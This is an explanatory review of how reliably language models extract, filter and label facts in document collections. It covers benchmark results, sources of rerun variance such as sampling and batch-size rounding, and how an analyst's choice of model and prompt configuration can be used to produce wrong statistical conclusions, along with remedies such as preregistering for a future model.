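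### Facts in longer documents

Most of SemBench's texts are short. *Unstructured Data Analysis using LLMs* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UDA-Bench, which also covers long texts such as financial reports. UDA-Bench has 240 queries, and its main test compares seven systems, all using GPT-4.1-mini.

To get the right answers, the team built an ordinary database from the documents. Doctoral students chose 147 kinds of fact to look for, such as a judge's name or a company's net profit, and 30 graduate students then spent about 10,000 hours finding them. SQL can calculate the answer to any query about those facts from the finished database.

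The students also compared their labels with the output of several language models, including GPT-4.1, and rechecked them. This helps catch oversights but is less likely to reveal a mistake that a student and the models share.

There were too many health documents for people to label them all, so language models first picked out about 6,100 of the 100,000 as being about diseases, drugs or medical institutions, and people labeled only these. The benchmark treats the other documents as containing nothing to extract. If the models missed a document about a drug, a system that correctly extracts facts from it loses points.

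The systems extracted facts much better from some kinds of documents than from others:

| Documents | Number | Average length in tokens | F1 of the better systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 1,000 | 789 | About 0.85 |
| Basketball players, teams, owners and cities | 225 | 8,047 | About 0.85 |
| Australian court cases | 566 | 5,609 | About 0.66 |
| Company financial reports | 100 | 130,633 | About 0.52 |
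| Health documents | 100,000 | 10,649 | About 0.51 |

Another reason, besides length, is that some facts require inference or interpretation. The court cases are shorter on average than the basketball pages, but a reader has to infer some of their facts, such as whether a judgment was the first one in a case. In the financial reports, "business cost" means raw materials and wages for a car maker but goods and deliveries for a supermarket, so a reader has to decide which figures to add up.

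On the three harder collections, the best systems gave the model whole documents. Systems that selected only passages that seemed relevant were cheaper but often missed the one with the answer.

Deng and colleagues compared filters that ask the model for a yes-or-no answer with filters that have it extract the relevant fact and then check the condition separately. LOTUS, which asks for a direct answer, did worse than three systems that extract the fact first on the artists and basketball collections. It beat many of the others on the harder collections, probably because it reads whole documents. Because the systems also differ in how much of each document they read, the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking for a direct answer.

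There is less evidence on counts and joins, which were each tested on five basketball queries. One shortcut for counts and averages by category groups passages with similar embeddings and treats each group as one category. This was cheaper than extracting every category, but its relative error was very high. A shortcut for joins used a search to discard unlikely documents, but it also discarded some that matched.

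### Matching defect reports to bulletins

Shelob, also by Wang and colleagues, resembles the manufacturer's problem more closely. It takes the retailer's database from TPC-DS, a standard test for conventional databases, and adds written return reports, bulletins about known defects, and release notes. Its five queries are joins, such as matching return reports to bulletins that cover the reported defect. The largest version has 15,005 reports and 36 bulletins, or about 540,000 possible pairs.

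The full version of JEVDB first discards pairs that can't match, for instance because they concern different components. Jev then judges the rest, and a generative model, gpt-6-luna, decides the uncertain ones. The other three systems also used gpt-6-luna. The table gives the average F1 over the five queries, in percent, or the number that finished within the limit of 20 minutes per query:

| System | Smallest version | Middle version | Largest version |
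|---|---|---|---|
| JEVDB | 97.5 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| JEVDB-Flash | 66.3 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| Palimpzest | 95.4 | 1 finished | None finished |
| LOTUS | 79.5 | 1 finished | None finished |
| ThalamusDB | 1 finished | 1 finished | None finished |

On the smallest version, Palimpzest was almost as accurate as JEVDB but cost about $17, compared with $0.37 for JEVDB. JEVDB's main advantages are therefore speed and cost.

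JEVDB-Flash shows how much accuracy can depend on the question. Two of the five queries compare the same return reports with the same bulletins but ask different things about them, and JEVDB-Flash had an F1 of 85–89% on one and 24–30% on the other. Its scores on the four SemBench joins it ran, between 0.80 and 0.92, did not indicate that its accuracy could vary this much.

The full version's high scores warrant some caution because the same team built the system and the benchmark, and the paper does not explain where the reference answers came from. If a language model wrote or checked them, the scores partly measure agreement between models. The scoring also excludes wrongly accepted pairs whose correct answer is ambiguous, which makes the task easier than matching real reports.

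### Applying the scores to a new corpus

An F1 score from a benchmark can be far too optimistic when matches are rarer in the new corpus. The manufacturer's filter has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, which would give an F1 of 0.93 on a test set where half the letters report injuries. With the same recall and specificity, its F1 on the manufacturer's own letters is 0.53, because only 2% of them report injuries. Recall and specificity don't depend on prevalence in this way, but they can still change with the question and the kind of document.

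The models may also have been trained on the benchmarks' data. SemBench uses labeled datasets from Kaggle, a public data-sharing site, and UDA-Bench's basketball pages come from Wikipedia. A model could give a player's birth date from its training data without finding it on the page, but it could not do this for the details of a private complaint letter. Neither Lao and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues measure how much this raises the scores. This could be tested by changing facts in the documents and checking whether the model's answers match the changed text.

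Errors in the labels can move scores in either direction, and even a small error rate matters when matches are rare. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 complaint letters report real injuries, and the labelers find all of them but also mark 1% of the other letters as injuries. The labels then contain 2,980 injury letters. A filter that made no mistakes would appear to miss 980 of them and get an F1 of 0.80, while a filter that repeated the labelers' mistakes would score 1.

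On one of the single-number film queries, three of SemBench's four systems scored 0.64. Since they use different prompts, the cause may be something they share, such as the model or the labels. JEVDB-Flash, which uses a different model, came much closer to the labels, so the labels probably don't explain all of the error.

Some tests are also small. Lao and colleagues used only 200 rows in the main table for the wildlife and Wikipedia scenarios because larger tests were expensive. If a query has 50 true matches and a system finds 45, its measured recall is 0.90, but a 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. That interval accounts only for chance in the choice of documents, not for variation between questions, which was far larger for JEVDB-Flash.

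The models in the two larger benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, date from 2025 and are now old. Lao and colleagues also switched off Gemini's reasoning in the main tests to save time and money. When Deng and colleagues tried five models on five queries about court cases, the stronger models did better. Current models would probably score higher on both benchmarks, but the old scores are not enough to calculate how much higher.

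The comparisons between methods are more likely to remain valid. A better model can't recover a matching pair that LOTUS discards before it reaches the model, or a passage with the answer that a system never gives the model. An analyst can use such results to choose a method or to decide where to look for mistakes. But the manufacturer has to have people read some of its own letters to find out how many injuries the filter misses in them.

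## Why the same query gives different results when run again

Suppose the manufacturer runs its injury filter on Monday and counts 4,740 letters. On Tuesday it runs the filter again on the same letters, with the same settings, and counts 4,752. This difference is rerun variance. It can come from how the model picks its words, the computers that run it, an update to the model, or random choices in the query system.

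### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The system then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, and a lower T favors high-scoring tokens more strongly. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% for one letter at T = 1, two runs would disagree about that letter 42% of the time. At T = 0.2, the probability of "yes" rises to almost 99%, and two runs would disagree roughly 3% of the time. At T = 0, the system always takes the highest-scoring token.

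*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) measured this effect with two older models that labeled distorted patterns of thinking in short texts. With one of its prompts, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered GPT-4o's agreement with itself from 0.63 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4's agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

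Users can't always choose the temperature. Lao and colleagues set it to zero in the three research systems they tested, but BigQuery doesn't offer the setting. According to *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano allow only a temperature of 1. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed reproduces an answer only if the model, its input and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same, which a customer of a hosted service usually can't ensure.

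### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a server can give different answers to the same request. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. BF16 has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each sum rounds back down.

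A model performs a huge number of these additions for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes differences between runs of the same query mainly to batch size, which varies with the load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). The result of a query can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at the time. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Many people had blamed the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the paper rejects this as the main cause because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

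Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The two texts diverged from that word on because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Such ties are more likely to occur in long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran several small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for one model that reasons at length before answering, and below 2 points for two models that answer more directly. A filter that lets the model reason first is therefore probably less repeatable than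 one that asks only for "yes" or "no", though it may be more accurate.

### Why only some letters change

Most complaint letters are easy to classify. For a complaint about the color of a toaster, a model may give "no" a probability of 99.9%, which is too high for rounding error to change the answer.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They gave four open models exam-style questions and ran each question 50 times, in batches with other questions, on four kinds of processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The results were similar for all models and processors, and the variation grew with batch size.

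The underlying scores varied by about the same amount everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" at T = 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". Suppose that rounding errors lower d by 0.1:

| Probability of "yes" before | Probability after | Answer at temperature zero |
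|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.485 | Changes from "yes" to "no" |
| 0.80 | 0.784 | Stays "yes" |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | Stays "yes" |

At temperature zero, only letters with a probability close to 0.5 can flip. At higher temperatures, the letter at 0.80 can flip too, mainly because of random sampling.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how unstable a model's answers are, if the analyst records the token probabilities. The manufacturer could then list the letters for which "yes" had a probability near 0.5, instead of running the filter several times. They haven't tested this on filters. The method may also fail for a model that reasons before answering, because the final "yes" can have a probability near 1 even if slightly different reasoning would have led to "no".

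### Changes in the model and the query system

A provider may update a model without changing its name, so next month's query could run on a different model without the analyst noticing. One precaution is to rerun the query on a fixed set of letters from time to time. If many more answers change than usual, the provider may have changed something. Rerun variance does not include the effect of deliberately choosing another model.

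The query system can also make random choices. LOTUS, for example, uses a sample of the data to set the similarity threshold for its joins. Lao and colleagues found that the sample, and therefore the threshold, differed from run to run. This changed the number of pairs the model judged, so LOTUS's costs varied more than those of the other systems in the online fashion shop scenario. A stricter threshold can also exclude a true match that the previous run found.

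Failed calls add to the variation. If a query skips failed calls, and a busy server fails on 50 letters on Monday and a different 50 on Tuesday, the two runs cover slightly different sets of letters.

### Stable totals, changing lists

Lao and colleagues repeated each SemBench experiment five times. In the main tests, the standard deviation of a system's average quality was between 0.00 and 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. BigQuery varied the most, which they attribute to its hidden temperature setting.

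These figures understate how much single queries can vary. Lao and colleagues calculate the deviation of an average over n queries as

√(σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / n,

where σᵢ is the deviation of query i. BigQuery's 0.03 comes from 12 queries in the fashion shop scenario. If all 12 varied equally, each would have a deviation of about 0.10. If a single query caused all the variation, its deviation would be about 0.36.

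When models choose from a fixed set of labels, their scores can be very stable between runs. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) had models sort websites into given categories, such as governmental or not, five times at temperature zero. The standard deviation of accuracy and F1 never exceeded 0.008.

Two runs can return nearly the same total but select different documents. Suppose 4,240 complaint letters get a "yes" on every run, and another 1,000 borderline letters each get one half the time, independently of one another. The average count is 4,740. Two runs will disagree on about 500 letters, but roughly 250 of these will enter the list and 250 will leave it, so the totals will typically differ by only about 22. About 5% of the letters on the first run's list will be missing from the second's, even though the count changes by only about 0.5%.

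Table rows with small counts are less stable. If 16 of a product's letters are borderline, they add 8 to its count on average, but often 6 or 10, so two products with similar counts can easily swap places. The flips cancel out only if they are independent. A model update that made all 1,000 borderline letters a "yes" would raise the total to 5,240.

An analyst has to compare the answers document by document to detect changes in the list. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) did this for 428 reports of software problems. It ran every combination of model and prompt three times and measured the average scores, their spread, and the share of reports that got the same label in all three runs.

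### When one decision affects every row

Some systems have the model write a program that searches the documents, instead of having it read each one. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) tested this on computer logs, where many lines follow the same few patterns. Their system, Sieve, gives the model sample log lines and has it write code that answers the analyst's question. The code then processes the entire log without further model calls.

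Simple queries on three kinds of log were repeated five times, with different amounts of information about the log's format. Most queries had the same F1 every time, but about 5% varied between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (complete success). A single different choice in these queries, such as searching for the wrong phrase, affects every line of the log, whereas random changes in individual decisions partly cancel out in a filter that reads each letter separately.

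In many of the tests, the largest standard deviation for a query was 0.447, which is the value when one of five runs fails and the rest succeed, or the reverse. An analyst who ran such a query only once could easily miss the problem. Sieve asks the model to try again if the code crashes, but this doesn't help when the code runs normally and returns the wrong lines.

Answers were more stable when the model had better information. For one kind of log, the typical query had a deviation of 0.42 when the model received no examples of the format and close to zero when it received them. Saving and reusing a working program also removes the variation, since the same code gives the same answer on the same log.

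### Why summaries vary more than labels

A filter produces one short answer per letter, while a summary may contain hundreds of tokens. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of changing between runs. A one-token answer stays the same 99.9% of the time, but a 500-token summary does so only 61% of the time. A summary also has many acceptable versions. One run might list "late delivery" and "damaged parcels" as separate complaints, while another combines them into "shipping problems".

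Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured this on customer-support feedback. They asked eight models for the main reasons customers gave feedback, their biggest problems and their top feature requests, along with a count for each theme. The models received 100 records at once and answered each question up to ten times. To compare two runs, the team matched themes with similar names and calculated

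theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs and M is the number they share. If each run lists five themes and they share two, the churn is 0.6.

Average churn ranged from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Even with the most stable model, two runs typically shared only about two themes in five. When a theme did appear in both runs, its counts differed by 8% to 25% on average, depending on the model.

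Measured churn depends on how similar two names must be to count as a match. In a later test of Claude Fable 5, also with 100 records, churn was 0.36 with a loose rule, 0.55 with the standard one and 0.81 with a strict one. Some of the measured change may therefore be only a difference in wording. With the standard rule, churn rose to 0.62 for 1,000 records and 0.73 for 5,000, but the figure for 5,000 is very uncertain because only three valid answers per question remained.

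Bagal and colleagues then compared three methods on 1,000 records, all with Claude Opus 4.8:

| Method | Theme churn | Difference in counts of shared themes | Cost of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call reads all the records | 0.765 | 24% | $21.82 |
| Ten calls read 100 records each, and another merges their answers | 0.841 | 25% | $37.30 |
| An agent uses themes and labels stored beforehand | 0.104 | 0% | $16.54 |

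Stored labels made the results more stable because the system had already assigned records to themes. The themes the agent reported still varied somewhat between runs, but the count for a given theme never changed. Splitting the work into batches, as many summarizing functions do, didn't make the results more stable.

The cost of the third method excludes the original labeling. Bagal and colleagues also caution that recreating the themes and labels could bring the instability back. Using fewer model calls to create the themes may reduce it. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared two ways of generating categories over five runs each. The method that relied more on conventional clustering and less on model calls generally produced more stable structures.

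### Making results repeatable

Batch-invariant computation keeps the order of additions the same regardless of batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that it reduced the number of different texts in a test from 80 to one, but increased the time for one task from 26 seconds to 42. Only someone who controls the server can turn it on, so customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to do so.

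Making one request repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) took a batch of ten requests that didn't need repeatable answers and added one that did. The whole batch then had to use the slower method, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) describes an approach that pads batches to fixed shapes so that the server can keep using its fast routines. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of batch-invariant computation.

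Like batch size, the way a server processes a prompt can alter the order of additions, since it may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups they tried gave identical token scores in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four produced some differences. Such differences don't always change the answer. Their own system, Vosti, gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but was slower than SGLang's repeatable mode.

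More precise arithmetic is another option. With 32-bit numbers, the reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested had the same accuracy on the mathematics problems in all twelve setups, instead of a 9-point deviation in accuracy. Storing a model in 32-bit numbers takes twice as much memory as storing it in 16-bit numbers, so they propose storing it in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

Most analysts will find it easier to save the results. The manufacturer can request a specific model version, where the provider offers one, and store each letter's answer with the version, prompt and settings. Anyone can then recount the stored answers at almost no cost and get the same table. But this saves only the model's first answer, so if a borderline letter had an even chance of a "yes", a stored "yes" hides that uncertainty.

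Repeated runs reveal the uncertainty, but each one costs as much as the first. Reading all the letters three times would cost about $1,200, at the earlier price of about $400 per run. Running the filter three times on 1,000 randomly chosen letters would cost about $12 and give a good estimate of how often its answers change. The manufacturer could also combine several runs by majority vote to check the model's output as well as measure its stability.

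### Repeatable mistakes

None of these remedies makes the answers correct. Qin and colleagues define a system as repeatable if the same request gives the same scores and tokens, which can still be wrong. In SemBench, ThalamusDB's average quality in the fashion shop scenario was only 0.44, with a deviation of 0.00 over five runs.

Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove bias either. If the manufacturer ran its filter ten times and the counts ranged from 4,720 to 4,760, it might report "4,740, give or take 20" even though the true number of injury letters was 2,000.

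## How the analyst's choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

Before running the injury filter, the manufacturer's analyst has to choose a model, a prompt, decoding settings such as the temperature, and a rule for turning answers into labels, such as whether "possibly" counts as a "yes". Together these choices form a configuration. Five models, six prompts, two temperatures and two ways to treat "possibly" give 120 configurations. Even if all of them are reasonable, they won't all produce the same table of injuries.

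Rerun variance is a separate problem because it occurs even when the configuration stays the same. A configuration can give identical results on every run and still lead to a conclusion that most other configurations contradict.

Changing a single label can change whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose the manufacturer has 500 letters about each of two heaters and wants to know whether one causes more injuries. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two heaters were equally dangerous. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If the filter accepts 30 letters about the first heater and 17 about the second, the p-value is 0.052. If a reworded prompt makes it accept one more letter about the first heater, the p-value falls to 0.038, and the analyst can report a significant difference.

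This problem resembles p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the same data, for example by dropping outliers or looking at subgroups, until one gives a significant result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of configuration, whether or not the analyst intended them. They distinguish it from p-hacking because the choice changes the labels, and therefore the data, before the analysis begins. In *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card argues instead that LLM hacking is a special case of p-hacking, because the texts are the data and labeling them is already part of the analysis. Either way, language models give the analyst more freedom, since any plausible prompt creates a new classifier without training or labeled examples.

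### Accidental risk and deliberate feasibility

Let θ* be the true conclusion, Φ the set of reasonable configurations, and θ̂(φ) the conclusion that configuration φ gives. Baumann and colleagues set L(φ) to 1 if θ̂(φ) differs from θ* and to 0 if it doesn't. The risk is the average of L over configurations drawn at random:

risk = E[L(φ)], with φ drawn from Φ.

A particular wrong conclusion θ′ is feasible if at least one configuration gives it:

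F(θ′) = 1 if θ̂(φ) = θ′ for some φ in Φ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the two heaters are equally dangerous, but 6 of the 120 configurations show a significant difference. An honest analyst who picks one configuration at random has a 5% risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, while one who wants to report a difference can keep trying configurations until one of those six comes up.

### A test on 37 labeling tasks

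Baumann and colleagues measured both quantities on 37 labeling tasks from 21 published datasets. One task was to classify sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The team used 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

They then split each dataset into two groups in various ways to get 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each configuration, and counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if the two differed. The conclusion could be wrong in three ways:

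| Error | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where there is none | 25.8% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 8.0% |
| Misses a real difference | 59.1% | 37.0% | 31.7% | 93.0% |
| Finds a real difference in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk | 50.3% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 52.6% |

The first row covers hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which they do. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, which weights both kinds of hypothesis equally.

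The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half, which is hardly better than random labels. Missed differences make up about half of GPT-4o's overall risk. GPT-4o does better than the smallest model only because it misses and reverses fewer real differences, and its rate of false positives (reported differences that don't exist) is no lower.

Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the estimate from human labels in only 2.7% of cases.

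The risk varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humor and 51% for labeling how tweets frame content moderation. The content moderation dataset has only 150 tweets, so a few different labels can easily change a test's result.

An analyst who selects a configuration to get a particular result has a much easier time:

| Wrong conclusion | Any of the 18 models | Any of the 7 best models | Any of the 7 best, if two prompts agree |
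|---|---|---|---|
| Report a difference where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| Hide a real difference | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| Reverse a real difference | 68.3% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

The widely quoted figures of 94.4% and 68.3% are the shares of hypotheses for which the wrong conclusion was feasible. Both include very weak models, which a careful reader might question. Restricting the choice to the seven best models makes reversals much harder to produce, but false positives remain feasible for most hypotheses.

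The errors are also far from independent. The seven best models, with five prompts each, give 35 configurations. If each configuration had an independent 27% chance of a false positive, roughly the average for these models, practically every hypothesis would get a false positive from at least one of them. Only 69.7% did, so the false positives are concentrated on certain hypotheses.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

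To find out when conclusions go wrong, Baumann and colleagues ran a regression on 1.4 million results. It explained 15.4% of the variance, and these were the main contributors:

| Predictor | Share of the explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| The F1 score of the labels | 7.7% |
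| The model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt includes examples, and how detailed it is | About 0.1% |

Baumann and colleagues call closeness to the significance threshold the strongest predictor, but the top row only records whether a result was significant, not how close it was. Distance alone accounts for 10.2%. Closeness clearly still matters, since the false positive rate approached 70% when the p-value from the human labels was near 0.05. Card points out that this comes more from using a fixed threshold than from using language models. In the heater example, one changed letter would tip the result whether a person or a model had labeled it.

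Labels can be accurate overall and still lead to wrong conclusions, as they did for half the hypotheses in one task where the labels had an F1 of 0.93. One reason is that a model can make more mistakes on one group than on another, as with the letters about toasters and heaters. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that the estimate then depends on the choice of model, because each model has its own pattern of errors.

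The most accurate configuration can lead to a worse conclusion than a less accurate one. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) compared configurations for labeling sentiment in MELD, a dataset of conversations. The text-only configuration was the most accurate, at 61.0%, but its labels reversed the direction of an effect involving negative sentiment. The best configuration that combined text and images was 58.9% accurate and missed that effect without reversing it.

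### Why prompts matter little on average

Prompts explain little of the variance in errors, even though an analyst can get almost any result by choosing among models and prompts. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses and five prompts, and each prompt leads to a wrong conclusion on a different 20 hypotheses. Every prompt then has a 20% risk of error, so knowing which one the analyst used doesn't help predict an error, and the prompt explains none of the variance. But for each hypothesis, one of the five prompts gives the wrong conclusion.

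The regression also classifies prompts very roughly, by whether they include examples and how detailed they are. It adjusts for F1 score too, which differed by more than 10 percentage points on average between a model's best and worst prompts, so part of the prompts' effect is counted as an effect of F1.

Other studies have found small average effects. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 64 prompts per model on the same political science texts. Adding explicit classification rules improved agreement with human labels the most, but only by about 3 percentage points. Labels often varied most across prompts for texts that people also found hard to classify, though this depended on the model.

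In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), models labeled texts for offensive language and hate speech. Asking for both labels at once, with offensive language first, raised the share of texts labeled offensive by 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for each separately. This average effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis let the effect differ between models. The same change of format can raise the share for one model and lower it for another, so a prompt that works well with one model may not work well with another. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested tasks such as sorting congressional bill titles into 21 topics, and found that performance depended on the prompt, the task and the model. It recommends validating each case separately.

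Rewording can have larger effects when the model also decides what to read. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search for documents only when the model seems to need them. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed one model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. In a document analysis, rewording could alter both which evidence the model reads and how it judges that evidence.

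Analyses that produce similar totals can still lead to different conclusions. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) measured how negative and how emphatic speakers were in videos. The share of negative statements differed by only 6 percentage points on average between methods and processing pipelines. But in 49% of cases, a language model and a keyword method gave opposite results on whether negativity and emphasis rose together or moved in opposite directions. Similarly, two configurations could give the manufacturer similar injury totals but opposite answers about whether injuries are linked to, say, the product's age.

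### How wrong are the wrong conclusions?

All these risk figures depend on treating the human labels as correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, but Card notes that a strong model may still be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who labeled some of the datasets. If it is, some of the conclusions counted as errors could be correct.

Even if the human labels were perfect, chance would still affect which texts ended up in the dataset. To account for this, Baumann and colleagues repeated their calculation 1,000 times, each time treating an effect as real with an estimated probability. The overall risk changed little, but false positives became more common and missed effects less common.

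They also tested whether the estimates from model labels and human labels differed from each other, regardless of which side of the threshold each fell on. Among the wrong conclusions, the two estimates were statistically distinguishable in 58–66% of cases, depending on the model. In the other 34–42%, the conclusion changed even though the estimates weren't clearly different.

Card's other main concern is the choice of hypotheses. Fewer than half of the 2,361 came from information in the original datasets, such as an author's party or gender. The rest came from splitting the texts automatically, for example by length or by whether they contain a certain word. Such a word can influence the model's label directly, which could create a difference that the human labels don't show. The hypotheses also include random splits, where any true difference is due to chance. Card argues that these would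 give the cleanest measure of false positives, but Baumann and colleagues don't report them separately.

These objections weaken the 31% figure more than they weaken the finding that analysts can select their results. If two configurations give opposite conclusions about the same texts, at least one must be wrong, whatever the quality of the human labels. Card also describes a parallel study by Yang, Xu and colleagues in which different models generally gave similar estimates, with some extreme outliers. An honest analyst would usually get an estimate close to the others, but one looking for a particular result could choose an outlier.

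### Newer models

The 18 models are now old, and the gains from size shrank as models got larger. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) cut the risk for Llama models by 13.7 percentage points, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5. These results are weak evidence about models trained since then with other methods.

Some recent evidence is more favorable. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had models classify messages that participants had sent one another. On data from three published articles, the models met both reliability standards the researchers propose.

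In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, each in 11 configurations. They chose tasks with no effect to find, which avoided the problem of unreliable human labels. In the first task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The correct count is almost certainly zero, because chatbots weren't yet widely available.

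Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews as AI-written in any of the eight configurations when it read them one at a time, but labeled 11 to 13 when it read them in batches of ten. Putting several letters into one call to save money could change the manufacturer's count in the same way. The five newest models wrongly labeled at most two reviews as AI-written in any configuration.

In the second task, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate less. Nothing had happened between the days to change people's diets, and the second day was lower in calories in about half the pairs. Thomas and colleagues count a configuration as hacked if it picks the second day at least 53% of the time. For the first task, the threshold is labeling 3% of reviews as AI-written. By these standards, four of the six newest models could still be hacked in at least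 one of the two tasks.

But 53% is a low threshold for 100 pairs of days, since a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. So with newer models, the study mostly demonstrates small shifts. However, an analyst could try many more than 11 configurations, and the same small shift would be significant in a larger corpus.

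### Choosing the configuration in advance

Scientists guard against p-hacking by preregistering their studies, which means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting data. This works less well with language models, because an analyst can run an available model on a corpus of letters a hundred times, choose the best result and only then register that configuration, and nobody else could tell.

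Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering for a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. The analyst develops the prompt and the analysis on current models.
2. The analyst publishes the full configuration, the statistical test and a rule for which future models qualify.
3. When the first qualifying model comes out, the analyst runs the registered analysis on it and reports the result.

Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks in the peer-review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task failed on the next model, nearly three quarters in each task. Six of these models came out after the team registered the experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had hacked the last model released before the registration, but only one of them also hacked Grok 4.20, the first model released after it. When the team added real effects of known size to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often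 as a repeat test with the same model did.

The rule protects against hacking by removing the analyst's chance to search among configurations. In the diary task, a configuration that had hacked one model also hacked the next in 27% of cases, barely more than the 24% of all combinations that counted as hacked. Moving to the next model is therefore almost like picking a combination at random, which can still produce a hack by accident. Even when an analyst deliberately registered the most promising configuration, the rule stopped at least 60% of hacks.

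The median wait for the next model in the study was about ten days, so waiting causes little delay. If the manufacturer worries that a new model would handle its letters badly, the registered plan can set conditions that the model must meet, such as a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unusable answers, as long as those conditions don't depend on the result.

For an internal report, it may be enough for the analyst to choose a configuration on a separate set of letters, write it down, and run it once on the full corpus. Baumann and colleagues recommend recording every configuration tried, so readers can see how much choice the analyst had. They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk.

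### Reporting many configurations

The analyst could run many configurations and report all the results, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. If 115 of the manufacturer's 120 configurations show more injuries for the first heater, the finding doesn't depend much on the analyst's choice of configuration. If only 65 do, the analyst should tell readers that the finding depends heavily on that choice.

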